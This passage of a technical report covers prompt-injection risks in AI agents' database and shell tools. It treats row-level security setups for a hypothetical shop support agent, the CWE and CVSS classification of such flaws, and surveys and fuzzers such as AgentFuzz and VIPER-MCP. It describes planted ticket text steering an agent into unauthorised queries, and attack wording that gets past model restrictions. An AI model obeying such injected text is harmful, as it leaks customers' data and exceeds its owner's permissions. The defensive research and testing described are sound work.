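Supabase's read-only mode would have stopped the agent from adding the message. Supabase now runs queries in that mode as a database user without write permission. But Willison still considers the risk enormous, and an agent can leak data through a different tool. The shop's support agent, for instance, writes to customers as part of its job.

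Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reports no case of a customer losing data this way. The company objected to the claim that its MCP server bypassed row-level security, which restricts the rows each role can see. It said the protection was still "fully enforced" and the server was running with higher privilege. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since PostgreSQL applied row-level security as designed, but that design exempts some roles, including the one the agent used.

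Supabase had also tried to make the model more cautious. It wrapped query results in warnings, checked that weaker models resisted the attack, and experimented with classifiers. It found that these measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Its main advice is to connect agents only to development databases or anonymised copies, and its documentation says never to connect the server to production data. A coding agent can test a program on invented customers, but a support agent needs the real orders to answer Ortiz, so the shop has to limit which rows the agent can read.

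### Row-level security

Ordinary grants apply to whole tables or columns. Row-level security adds a condition, called a policy, that decides which rows a role can use. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives examples much like this one:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  USING (customer_login = current_user);
```

`current_user` is the role running the query. PostgreSQL checks the policy for every row, so `SELECT status FROM orders` returns only the orders that belong to that role. This is similar in effect to the query rewriting that Pedro and colleagues tested, but the database applies the condition itself, so no separate parser has to find every reference to the table.

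PostgreSQL checks the policy before it runs any function from the query, except functions that a superuser has marked as unable to leak information. If a function ran first, it could reveal hidden rows by including their contents in an error message.

If a table has row-level security turned on but no policy, ordinary roles see no rows. This default is safe, but it can break the shop's other programs, so the shop needs to write policies for them before turning the feature on.

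Superusers, roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute and, normally, the table's owner can still see every row. The owner can use the FORCE setting to apply the policies to itself too, which helps against mistakes. But the owner can also turn row-level security off, so an injected query that runs as the owner could do the same.

If the shop added a policy to the customer table, two of the four earlier roles, the superuser and the owner, would still get the full customer list. A role that reads all tables through PostgreSQL's built-in `pg_read_all_data` would get only the rows its policies allow.

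Adding a policy can also widen access, because PostgreSQL normally combines policies with OR and shows a row if any of them allows it. A developer can mark a policy as restrictive instead, and then every row has to satisfy it as well. For example, a company that runs many shops on one database could give each shop its own database role and add a restrictive policy that limits the role to that shop's rows. A mistake in a later policy could then expose one customer's order to another customer of the same shop, but not to a different shop.

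### Whose rows?

A policy is only as good as the identity it checks. Pages on the shop's website all use one database role, whoever is signed in, and creating a role for every customer would be a lot of work. Many applications store the customer's number in a setting on the database connection instead:

```
application:  SET shop.customer_id = '52'
policy:       customer_id = current_setting('shop.customer_id')::int
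```

This works if the developer wrote all the queries, but not for `run_sql`, because the model's SQL can change the setting to 53. Connecting with a powerful role and then switching to a weaker one has a similar problem, because the query can switch back.

As with `order_status`, the customer's number should come from the shop's login system. For a whole-query tool, the number also has to be stored where the model's SQL can't change it.

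Connection pools add another way for this to fail. In the PostgreSQL server that Datadog Security Labs studied, a changed time limit stayed in force for the next user of the same connection. Datadog didn't test row-level security, but a customer number stored as a session setting persists in the same way:

```
ticket 881:  set the customer to 52, run a query, return the connection
ticket 882:  take the same connection, forget to set the customer
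result:      ticket 882 sees customer 52's orders
```

No attacker is involved in this example. The shop might not notice for a long time, because the query succeeds and returns plausible orders.

For queries the developer wrote, the application can set the number for a single transaction, and PostgreSQL discards it when the transaction ends. That isn't enough if the model's text can end the transaction or change a setting for the whole session. Closing the connection after each call, as Datadog's patch does, removes all session settings. Reconnecting usually adds little delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for the model.

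### A minimal setup for `run_sql`

The shop can combine these measures by creating a few logins for its agents and lending one to each open ticket. A small table, `assignment`, records which customer each login is currently working for. Only the shop's application can change that table. An administrator could set up the orders like this:

```
CREATE ROLE view_owner NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE agent_1 LOGIN;

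CREATE TABLE assignment (login text PRIMARY KEY, customer_id int);
GRANT SELECT ON orders, assignment TO view_owner;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT TO view_owner
  USING (customer_id = (SELECT a.customer_id FROM assignment a
                        WHERE a.login = current_user));

CREATE VIEW support_orders AS SELECT id, status FROM orders;
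ALTER VIEW support_orders OWNER TO view_owner;
GRANT SELECT ON support_orders TO agent_1;

ALTER ROLE agent_1 SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
ALTER ROLE agent_1 SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

The agent's login can read the view but has no rights to the table behind it. By default, PostgreSQL reads that table with the rights of the view's owner and applies the policies for that owner. `view_owner` doesn't own the table, so the policy applies to it. If the same role owned both the table and the view, PostgreSQL would skip the policy and the agent would see every order. `current_user` still refers to the agent's login inside the view, so the policy matches the right customer.

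The deliveries need a similar policy and view. The view could leave out the free-text delivery notes, since an outsider may have planted instructions in them. The administrator also has to revoke the default right to execute functions such as `email_of`.

When Ortiz's ticket arrives, the application looks up the account that opened it and assigns `agent_1` to customer 52. For each call, `run_sql` opens a connection as `agent_1`, sends the model's query as a single prepared statement and closes the connection. The application assigns the login to another customer only after the agent has finished with the ticket. If the application doesn't assign a new login to a customer, the policy finds no customer for that login and returns no orders.

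The model's SQL can change the five-second time limit, but PostgreSQL starts the timer when a statement begins, so the new limit applies only to later statements on the same connection. PostgreSQL has no similar role setting to limit the number of rows, so the tool has to stop reading after, say, 50 rows. It should also limit the total length of the result, because a query can combine thousands of rows into one long value.

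Suppose order 4417 belongs to Ortiz and order 4418 doesn't. The setup would then give these results:

| What the model sends | Result |
|---|---|
| `SELECT status FROM support_orders WHERE id = 4417` | The order's status |
| `SELECT status FROM support_orders WHERE id = 4418` | No rows |
| `SELECT name, email FROM customers` | Permission error |
| A command to delete every order | Error |
| A COPY command that starts a program | Permission error |
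| `SELECT pg_sleep(60)`, which waits for a minute | PostgreSQL cancels it after five seconds |
| A request for the names of all tables | The full list |

The last query works because PostgreSQL lets ordinary roles read most of its catalogue of tables, columns and functions. An attacker could learn how the shop organises its data, and perhaps find a function that an administrator forgot to restrict.

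The agent can still read everything about customer 52 that the views contain, whether or not the ticket requires it. If somebody has taken over Ortiz's account, the database will treat that person as Ortiz. A model can also keep sending queries that run for almost five seconds, so the application needs a limit on the number of calls per ticket.

The setup also prevents some legitimate work. A person who writes without signing in has no customer number, so the agent can't look up an order for them. An employee who asks whether a late van affected other customers will get an answer based only on Ortiz's deliveries. The model may treat those rows as the complete set, so the tool's description should include the one-customer limit.

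## How these flaws are classified and scored

Published records of security flaws usually include a CWE class, which names the type of mistake, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Both systems began long before AI agents, and people apply them inconsistently when an outsider reaches a flaw through a model.

### A class for each stage

CWE arranges its entries in a tree, from general to specific, and MITRE asks people to choose the entry that best fits a flaw's root cause. The table lists CWE entries for the shop's agent and for flaws from earlier sections.

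| What goes wrong | CWE class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A shell treats a value as a command | 78, OS command injection (a kind of 77, command injection) | The name "Ortiz; echo hello" in a shell string |
| A program treats a value as an option | 88, argument injection (also a kind of 77) | The name `--version` |
| A database treats a value as SQL | 89, SQL injection | The order number "4417 OR id = 4418" |
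| A program runs a value as code | 94, code injection, or 95 for functions such as `eval` | The hotel filter in Semantic Kernel |
| A blocklist misses a dangerous input | 184, incomplete list of disallowed inputs | A list that blocks SET but not `set_config` |
| A program checks permission incorrectly | 863, incorrect authorization | A restricted mode that runs a forbidden function |
| A tool has more rights than it needs | 250, execution with unnecessary privileges | `run_sql` logged in as a superuser |
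| A tool uses its rights for someone who lacks them | 441, confused deputy | `run_sql` fetching another customer's order for Ortiz |
| An application doesn't check what the model produces | 1426, improper validation of generative AI output | Passing on every tool argument unchanged |
| Outside text in a prompt works as an instruction | 1427, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting | A ticket that makes the model send another query |

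These entries come from versions 4.17 to 4.20 of the catalogue. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 (28 October 2026) added 16 weaknesses and deprecated three, so anyone filing a new record should check the current entry first.

In April 2026 MITRE also published *CWE VIEW*, a selection of 17 weaknesses for people who build or buy AI products. It includes CWE-77, 78, 94, 95, 250 and both classes for language models, but not 88, 89, 184, 441 or 863. Because 89 is SQL injection, a developer who used the selection as a checklist for `run_sql` would miss that flaw.

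### The mistake and the route to it

CWE-78, 88, 89, 94, 95 and 184 describe mistakes in a tool's code. These mistakes would exist even if a person typed the tool's inputs, and a developer can fix them without changing the agent. CWE-863, 250 and 441 concern access rights. Only CWE-1426 and 1427 describe the model's part in the attack.

MITRE's *CWE-1426* discourages analysts from using the entry to classify real flaws, because people often misinterpret it and MITRE may still change it. It also advises them to check for a better-known underlying weakness, because prompt injection can exploit many of them. MITRE compares many of these cases to second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores an attacker's text and later puts it into a query. The faulty query is the same as in ordinary SQL injection, but the attacker's text reaches it by a different route.

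MITRE allows CWE-1427 to be assigned to real flaws. It classes CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection because a prompt works rather like a command to the model. MITRE's *CWE-1427* gives the example of an application that puts two CWE numbers into a question for a chatbot. A user adds a request for a pirate poem to one of the numbers, and the chatbot writes the poem. The application could prevent this by accepting only CWE numbers.

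Ortiz's ticket fits CWE-1427 less well. MITRE warns that when the text comes from a third party, as in indirect prompt injection, the root cause may be a different weakness. Advisories use the label anyway. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors. Files in a malicious repository could replace the AI's standing instructions, which could eventually lead to command execution. The page lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, the class for including functionality from an untrusted source.

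One incident can fit several classes because an attack passes through several stages. With MS-Agent, for example, a hostile document steers the model (CWE-1427), the blocklist misses the resulting command (CWE-184) and the shell runs it (CWE-78). If the process has more rights than its task needs, CWE-250 also applies. CWE calls such a sequence a chain when one weakness makes the next exploitable. MITRE's *CWE-184* lists a chain in an AI agent platform, where an oddly written file path got past a blocklist and allowed command injection. Each label in a chain suggests a different repair, so a developer who reads a record with only one label may see only part of the problem.

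The confused deputy class is the broadest of these. Under MITRE's *CWE-441*, a program that forwards requests counts as vulnerable when it has different access from the requester, the attacker can't reach the target directly, and the attacker can create a request that the program wasn't meant to forward for them. The support agent meets all three conditions. But MITRE adds that most actively exploited flaws, including SQL injection and command injection, could be called confused deputies, since the vulnerable program already has the rights that the attacker uses. The label is little help in deciding what to repair in the code. MITRE's remedy is still useful. The program should pass the requester's identity all the way to the target, as the shop's `assignment` table does for each ticket.

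### Similar flaws under different labels

Labels for failures of read-only modes vary. Sawicki gives CWE-20, improper input validation, for the ProxySQL tool that ran a second statement. VulnCheck chose CWE-863, incorrect authorization, for Postgres MCP Pro, whose restricted mode ran functions it should have refused. Lutra Security titled the flaw in the AWS server for MySQL "Incomplete list of disallowed inputs", which is the name of CWE-184.

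All three classifications are defensible, because the tools failed to validate their input and checked permission incorrectly, and two of them relied on blocklists with gaps. GCVE's *Incorrect Authorization* defines CWE-863 as a permission check that a product performs incorrectly, which fairly describes any broken read-only mode. CWE-20 is so general that a reader learns almost nothing from it about how to repair the flaw.

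Argument injection flaws are also labelled inconsistently. The flaw in Anthropic's Git server, CVE-2025-68144, is labelled CWE-88. OSV's *CAI find_file Agent Tool has Command Injection Vulnerability Through Argument Injection* (2026) lists CWE-78, although the attack works by adding an option to `find`. CVE Find's *CWE-77 Detail* repeats MITRE's warning that people often choose the general class CWE-77 when they mean CWE-78.

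This makes counts and searches unreliable in both directions:

- A search for CWE-89 misses the ProxySQL and Postgres MCP Pro flaws.
- A search for CWE-88 misses the CAI flaw.
- A search for CWE-1427 misses both the CAI flaw and the one in the Git server, even though researchers described prompt injection as the way to exploit each of them.
- The same search returns some flaws that have nothing to do with models. In November 2026 vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 17 CVEs. One was in building-control software that could load an attacker's file in place of the real one. Someone may have typed 1427 instead of 427, the class for that kind of flaw.

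AWS classified a flaw in its strands-agents-tools package only as CWE-1427, according to GCVE. That label describes how the attack arrives, but not whether the tool passed the input to a shell, a database or something else.

The labels also affect rankings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* reports that SQL injection came second in MITRE's 2025 list, which was compiled from the classes behind 39,080 CVEs. A failure to enforce read-only access that is classified under CWE-20 or CWE-863 doesn't count toward SQL injection's total in such a list. To find out how often agents' tools have these flaws, someone has to search for several classes along with words such as "MCP", and then read the descriptions.

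### OWASP's lists

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes lists of the main risks for different kinds of application. Its entries describe dangers to an application, while CWE's describe mistakes in it. Two of the lists cover the shop's agent roughly as follows:

| Problem | List for language-model applications (2025) | List for agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket steers the model | LLM01, prompt injection | ASI01, agent goal hijack |
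| A tool passes the model's output to an interpreter unchecked | LLM05, improper output handling | ASI05, unexpected code execution |
| A tool has too many rights | LLM06, excessive agency | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse |

Sources differ on how the categories in OWASP's lists map to CWE. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) links prompt injection to five CWE classes, including CWE-77, CWE-89, CWE-94 and CWE-1427. It links excessive agency to missing authorization and missing authentication, whereas MITRE's *CWE-250* lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for unnecessary privileges. Shen and colleagues found that some threats to MCP systems fall into several of OWASP's agent categories but match none of them precisely.

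### How CVSS treats a model

A CVSS base score combines a fixed set of metrics, none of which is specific to AI models. Some metrics measure how hard the attack is, including what privileges the attacker needs and whether another person has to take part. Others measure how much the attack harms confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping the system running).

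The privileges rating depends on what access the attacker needs before the attack. If anyone can open a ticket, the rating is "none", even if the `run_sql` tool is logged in as a superuser. If only registered customers can open one, the rating is "low". The tool's own privileges affect the score only through the amount of harm the attack can do.

When CVSS scores user interaction, it counts only people as users, so the model isn't a user, but an employee who tells the agent to deal with a ticket is. Version 4.0 separates passive interaction, such as ordinary use of a program, from active interaction, such as dismissing a warning, and the employee's is probably passive. If the agent handles every new ticket automatically, no user is involved, and the score is higher even though the code is the same.

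Published records answer these questions in different ways:

| Flaw | Privileges the attacker needs | Does a user take part? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git server, CVE-2025-68144 | None | Passively | 6.3 (version 4.0) |
| CAI's `find_file` | None | Yes | 9.6 (version 3.1) |
| ProxySQL's read-only tool | None | No | 7.5 (version 3.1) |
| Postgres MCP Pro | None | No | 9.2 (version 4.0) |

ProxySQL's score fits an attacker who calls the tool directly. Sawicki's strongest case is a server that outsiders can reach over the network and whose owner hasn't set a password, so the attack needs neither a model nor an employee. If the attack instead came through an agent that an employee had started, version 3.1's formula would give a score of 6.5.

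In some records, the attacker must already have an account. According to GCVE, exploiting a GitLab flaw labeled CWE-1427 requires low privileges and a user's participation. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code that an "authorized attacker" can exploit. It is one of three flaws in that database labeled CWE-1426, a label whose use is discouraged.

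The records for the Git server and CAI both list attack complexity as low, so neither score seems to reflect the chance that a model refuses. This is probably sensible, because refusal rates change with the model and the wording of the attack, and a score that depended on them would soon be out of date.

### Three sets of scores for CVE-2025-68144

| Source | Version 3 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
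| Official CVE record | None | 6.3, medium |
| A database that reprints the record | 7.1, high | 6.3, medium |
| The Hacker News | 8.1 | 6.4 |

The official record from MITRE contains only the version 4.0 score. The database that reprints MITRE's description adds the 7.1, which follows from version 3.1's formula:

```
ease of attack:  8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62  =  2.835
harm:            6.42 × (1 − 1.00 × 0.44 × 0.78)   =  4.217
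total:           7.052, rounded up to 7.1
```

The numbers after the constant 8.22 in the first line represent a network attack, low complexity, no privileges required and user interaction required. The bracketed numbers in the second line represent no loss of confidentiality, high loss of integrity and low loss of availability. If the attack required no user interaction, 0.62 would become 0.85 and the score would be 8.2.

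Version 4.0 uses a table of ranked combinations instead of this formula, so the two versions can give different results for the same answers. Here the answers also differ, because the harm was scored under version 4.0 as falling entirely outside the vulnerable server, in the files that Git overwrites, but under version 3.1 as staying within the same security boundary. If the scorer had decided that it crossed the boundary, the version 3.1 score would have been 8.2 instead of 7.1. Either answer seems reasonable for a server meant to work on its user's files.

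The Hacker News may have mixed up two flaws in the same server. It lists scores of 7.1 and 6.3 for CVE-2025-68145, which are the scores the database shows for CVE-2025-68144.

These differences matter to a company that fixes "high" flaws before "medium" ones, because this flaw could go in either group. The database also gives the flaw an EPSS score of 0.02%. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the near future, not how severe the flaw is.

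A system's owner can adjust a CVSS score to fit that system. The 9.2 score for Postgres MCP Pro is based on a serious loss of confidentiality. At Brookhaven, where the server's database role can only run SELECT, an attacker who got past the check couldn't read the database host's files unless somebody had also granted the role that right. The laboratory could therefore enter a lower value for loss of confidentiality.

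### Tools built to run anything

It is harder to say whether a tool has a flaw at all when its purpose is to run whatever command or query it receives. Some vendors and researchers hold that such a tool works as designed, and that whoever deploys it is responsible for limiting its rights. Supabase came close to this position when it responded to the demonstration with the private tokens by pointing to the agent's higher privileges. Sun and colleagues likewise don't count a general shell tool as vulnerable.

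An old example in CWE-250 supports this position. A file transfer program on one operating system had a memory error and ran with special privileges, which made the error a vulnerability. MITRE notes that most such programs don't need extra privileges, so a memory error in them isn't a vulnerability. Similar reasoning applies to a developer who types a command into their own agent's shell tool, because they could have run the command anyway.

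One objection concerns tools that are supposed to restrict what they do. Sawicki argues that ProxySQL's failure to stay read-only as promised, which received a CVE, was a flaw regardless of what the database account could do. The CAI advisory similarly concerns a bypassed safeguard. It objects to `find_file` because the tool ran commands without asking the user, but it doesn't criticise CAI's general command tool.

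Vendors have changed their minds about whether breaking such promises counts as a vulnerability. Cyata's first report that the Git server failed to enforce its one-repository limit led to neither a CVE nor a fix, but the flaw later received both. AWS calls its MySQL server's read-only mode only a best-effort safeguard, yet it still published a CVE when the mode failed.

The other objection is that an outsider shouldn't control the tool, even if it has no stated limits on what it will run. Flowise, a program for building AI applications, has an agent that answers questions about data files by running Python that a model writes. GCVE describes a flaw that let someone without an account use prompt injection to run hostile Python on the server. The agent was meant to run the model's code, but the developers still treated the lack of a proper sandbox as a flaw and fixed it in version 3.1.0.

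AWS similarly gave a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted coding agent, two labels: CWE-78 (OS command injection) for the mistake and CWE-1427 (prompt injection) for the route. The record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes crafted content that the agent repeated back to the user. With certain models, this could let an outsider without an account run commands in a customer's development environment. AWS fixed the problem itself.

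The objections are convincing, but they don't make every general tool defective. If the author of `run_sql` promises no limits and only the tool's owner can influence the queries, the tool works as designed. Once the shop lets the same tool act on tickets from strangers, the vulnerability is in the shop's agent and the database role behind it, and the tool's author may have nothing to fix. Nobody is likely to issue a CVE for one shop's private setup, so the public registers probably omit many such cases.

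## How often the flaws are found, and how they are tested for

Because the public registers are incomplete, several research groups have searched tools directly for these flaws. Most start with taint analysis, which marks the values an outsider might control, follows them through the code and reports any that reach a sink without an adequate check.

### Following a value through the code

The starting points in an agent's tool are its arguments, since a model may fill them with an outsider's text. Any value built from a tainted value also becomes tainted. For the unsafe version of `find_log`, the analysis would run like this:

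```
name                                   tainted: a tool argument
command = "grep -r " + name            tainted: contains name
subprocess.run(command, shell=True)    report: tainted value in a sink
```

If the code passed `name` through `shlex.quote` first, a well-configured analysis would treat the result as safe for a shell and report nothing. Someone has to list the sinks and the functions that make values safe, and the analysis can miss a flaw if the sink involved isn't listed.

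The analysis is fast because it examines the code without running it. However, which function a Python program calls is often determined only at runtime, so the analysis can miss a real path or report one that no value could take.

### Why a reported path may not be a usable flaw

LLMSmith, an early tool, used a simpler method that followed function calls instead of individual values. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, used it to find 20 flaws in 11 frameworks for building applications with language models. Nineteen of the flaws allowed remote code execution. They then attacked 51 applications that seemed likely to be affected and succeeded with 17, running code in 16 and injecting SQL in one.

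In a later test, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Make Agent Defeat Agent*) ran LLMSmith on 20 popular open-source agents. Only 10 of its 342 reports were real flaws. In the other cases, users couldn't control the value, the analysis had connected the wrong functions, or the developer had added a check that LLMSmith didn't recognise.

When a model fills in the arguments, an attacker also has to get the model to choose the right tool and pass the value on unchanged. The 2025 study's tool, AgentFuzz, therefore tests the agent while it is running. It finds paths to sinks, has a model write requests that might trigger those sinks, and revises each request according to how far along the path it gets.

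AgentFuzz examined 828 places where the agents' code called a sink and found 34 flaws in 14 of the 20 agents. The researchers confirmed that all 34 were exploitable, although 14 of the flaws required extra wording to get past the model's restrictions. They also reviewed 83 of the places AgentFuzz had not reported. Users couldn't control the value in 78 of them, and strict checks protected four. The last was a flaw AgentFuzz had missed, in which the agent stored the harmful text and used it only after a later message.

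### VIPER-MCP

VIPER-MCP, which Sun and colleagues published in May 2026, applies a similar approach to MCP servers. It works in these steps:

1. Taint analysis looks for paths from tool arguments to sinks.
2. A second analysis identifies which tool contains each path.
3. A model writes four requests, in different styles, that might lead an agent to use that tool.
4. An agent connected to the running server handles the requests, while added code records what reaches the sink.
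5. Another model scores the results, and the system revises either the request's wording or the value it contains.

The researchers collected 47,647 public repositories and kept 39,884 that contained MCP servers in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They found 106 previously unknown flaws in these repositories, including the one in bytebot, and had received 67 CVE numbers by publication. They counted a flaw only if a request to the agent produced an observable effect through the vulnerable tool. About half of the flaws on their CVE list are command injection. The rest let an outsider reach files or network addresses that the tool should have blocked.

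Models often altered suspicious values, for example by neutralising special characters or substituting more ordinary values. This stopped some attempts but didn't reliably prevent attackers from exploiting the flaw. In the two cases that Sun and colleagues describe in detail, the attack succeeded after five and eight rounds of revision.

Changing the agent's model made little difference to how often the attacks worked. The researchers tried five models as the agent, with GPT-5.4-mini writing and scoring the requests, and the attacks reached a flaw in 83 to 88 of 130 vulnerable servers. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused to help write the attacks, but they still worked on 83 servers when it was the agent. A larger model might resist more often.

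The 106 flaws are a minimum for this collection. VIPER-MCP doesn't check for SQL, argument or code injection, and Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose purpose is to run commands. Some servers also won't start without outside services that the test doesn't provide.

### Error rates

Sun and colleagues also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged clean.

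| Scanner | Vulnerable servers found | Share missed | False alarms on clean servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 7.7% | 0% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 63.8% | 43.1% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 of 130 | 73.1% | 24.6% |

MCPSafetyScanner uses models to probe the server without guidance from its code. It often counted ordinary access to files or programs as evidence of a flaw. Cisco's scanner relied largely on the tools' descriptions, which don't show how the code handles the values it receives.

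The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had originally discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Sun and colleagues attribute its ten misses to kinds of flaw it doesn't cover, so all ten must be among the other 63 servers, of which it missed about 16%. That is still far better than either rival's overall result, though the rivals might also have done better or worse on those 63 servers than they did overall.

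Removing individual parts of VIPER-MCP had a large effect:

| Version | Vulnerable servers found | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 120 | 7.7% |
| Without the step that identifies the tool | 85 | 34.6% |
| With one general method of revision instead of two | 86 | 33.8% |
| With a random choice of which request to revise | 77 | 40.8% |

Every server in this test had a flaw, yet the version with random choices missed four in ten. If a developer tries a few hostile requests on an agent and they fail, that is therefore little evidence that the tool is safe.

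### Official servers and live servers

Akamai used an automated, AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers, focusing on how they connected to databases and other services. Its published account describes problems in three of them, including the Doris flaw, in which a database name could contain extra SQL.

Another flaw was in StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, a database for analysing live data. When the owner made the server available over a network, it accepted requests without a login. It checked only that a query began with SELECT, so anyone who could reach the server could read any table. The flaw, CVE-2026-49257, received the maximum severity score of 10.0. StarTree added an optional login two weeks after Akamai reported the problem, but Akamai says the weak query check is still in the code.

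The third problem was in Alibaba's server for its RDS database service, which also required no login. An outsider could learn table names and other details of a database's structure without injection, by using a tool that searched descriptions of the tables. Alibaba decided not to fix this, and Akamai referred the case to CERT/CC.

Akamai calls the three servers "representative samples" of a wider problem but doesn't give a total, so they don't show that only 1% of the official servers had flaws.

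In July 2026, Padilla (2026, *Exposed by Design*) sent harmless test values directly to the tools of 414 servers running on the public internet, with no model in between. The scanner flagged 38 of them (9.2%) for command injection, a category that here includes SQL injection. In one confirmed case, a test value made a document search return far more than a normal query did, and the developer has since released a patch.

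Padilla worked alone and hasn't measured the scanner's error rates, so the 38 are estimates rather than confirmed cases. Manual checks confirmed 68 flaws of all kinds. The survey also covers only servers that outsiders can reach over the internet. Clutch Security estimates that 86% of MCP servers run on developers' own machines (cited in Practical DevSecOps, 2026).

### Why the rates differ

Another survey, *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026), reported a much higher figure, with at least one weakness in 86% of the 222 popular Python servers whose code it analysed. *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) found far less in a review of 33 servers. Pattern matching flagged 27 possible problems, and only six remained after a manual check. The table compares these results with the others.

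| Study | Sample | What counted | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python servers | Many kinds of weakness, including missing logins | Code analysis only | 86% of servers |
| AgentFuzz | 20 popular agents with web services | Injection and related flaws | Working attacks | 70% of agents |
| LLMSmith | 51 applications that looked vulnerable | Running code or SQL | Working attacks | 33% of applications |
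| Padilla | 414 servers on the internet | Command or SQL injection | Scanner results from live tests | 9.2% of servers |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 server repositories | Command injection and two related flaws | Observed effects through an agent | 106 flaws, at most 0.3% of repositories |

The highest and lowest figures measure very different things. Kumar and colleagues count weaknesses that their tools reported in the code, without running the servers to confirm them. Missing authorisation made up 30.4% of their findings and SQL injection 6.7%, but these shares don't show how many servers had each problem.

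False alarms can also outnumber the real flaws in a large survey. Cisco's scanner would flag about 9,800 of the 39,884 repositories even if none had a flaw, assuming the same false-alarm rate as on the clean servers. VIPER-MCP avoids most false alarms by requiring an observed effect, but it therefore misses flaws it can't trigger.

The percentages also depend on which software was sampled, so none of them is a good estimate for all agents' tools. AgentFuzz tested large applications, which have many sinks, and LLMSmith tested applications chosen because they already looked vulnerable. The collection of 39,884 repositories probably includes many small servers that never run a command.

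Practical DevSecOps also repeats a claim that 43% of tested MCP servers were vulnerable to command injection. The percentage alone doesn't show how many servers were tested or what counted as vulnerable, so it adds little to this comparison.

### Which flaws people report

Counts of published flaws show what people have reported, not how common each kind is. Shi and colleagues, who developed SpellSmith, collected 53 reported flaws in 45 MCP servers, of which 27 were command injection and only two were SQL injection. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), command injection, flaws in file paths and remote code execution together made up most of the 24 cases. That study started with 119 CVE records and discarded most, partly because "MCP" has other meanings.

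SQL injection may look rarer than it is, because records of broken read-only modes are often labeled as something else. Shi and colleagues also gathered their cases by February 2026, before Hildebrand's findings on 14 SQL servers, and including those would make the count quite different.

### What a developer can test

Taint analysis is quick enough to run whenever the code changes. VIPER-MCP's took an average of 83 seconds per server, compared with about 15 minutes for the whole process. It uses CodeQL, a code analysis program that GitHub offers for open-source projects. The developer may need to configure such a program to treat tool arguments as untrusted, and should review its reports because some may not be real flaws.

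The next step is to call each tool directly with awkward but harmless values. Leaving out the model makes the test repeatable and prevents a refusal from hiding a flaw. For `find_log`, a short Python test can replace the sink with a stand-in that records what it receives:

```
from unittest.mock import patch

def test_name_stays_one_argument():
    value = "Ortiz; echo hello"
    with patch("subprocess.run") as run:
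        find_log(value)
    assert run.call_args.args[0] == ["grep", "-r", "--", value]
    assert not run.call_args.kwargs.get("shell")
```

The test fails if a later change joins the name to a shell command, removes the `--` separator or turns the shell back on. The test never runs grep or the value.

Other tests need a real database, preferably a copy with invented customer records. They should connect with the same database role as the agent, because a test that logs in as an administrator won't show what the agent can do.

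| Tool | Test | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| `find_log` | Search for O'Brien | The search works normally |
| `order_status` | Ask for order 4418 from Ortiz's account | No order |
| `run_sql` | Read the `customers` table | Permission error |
| `run_sql` | Send two harmless SELECT statements in one call | The database rejects them |

The search for O'Brien checks that a defence hasn't broken the tool for real customers. The tests of `run_sql` check its permissions and its one-statement limit.

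Tests through the whole agent are slower, but they can reveal problems that direct calls miss. AgentFuzz missed a flaw that depended on stored text, so one of these tests should save harmless text in a ticket and have the agent read it in a later session. AgentFuzz took about two hours of testing per flaw and cost at most $6.90 per agent at January 2025 prices, so a developer could run something similar before each major release.

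### Exploitation outside research

Little is known about how often attackers use these flaws. The surveys looked for vulnerable software rather than victims. TechRadar knew of no victims in the Git server case, and Supabase knew of none in the Supabase case.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. An injected command can arrive through a normal tool call, and with the ProxySQL flaw, a tool could report success without mentioning an extra write. Servers may also disappear before anyone investigates. Padilla found that 41.6% of the live servers confirmed in one scan were unreachable three days later.

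Attackers may not always need an injection flaw or a model. Across 640 live servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run shell commands without requiring a login. Anyone who can reach such a tool can send it a command directly.
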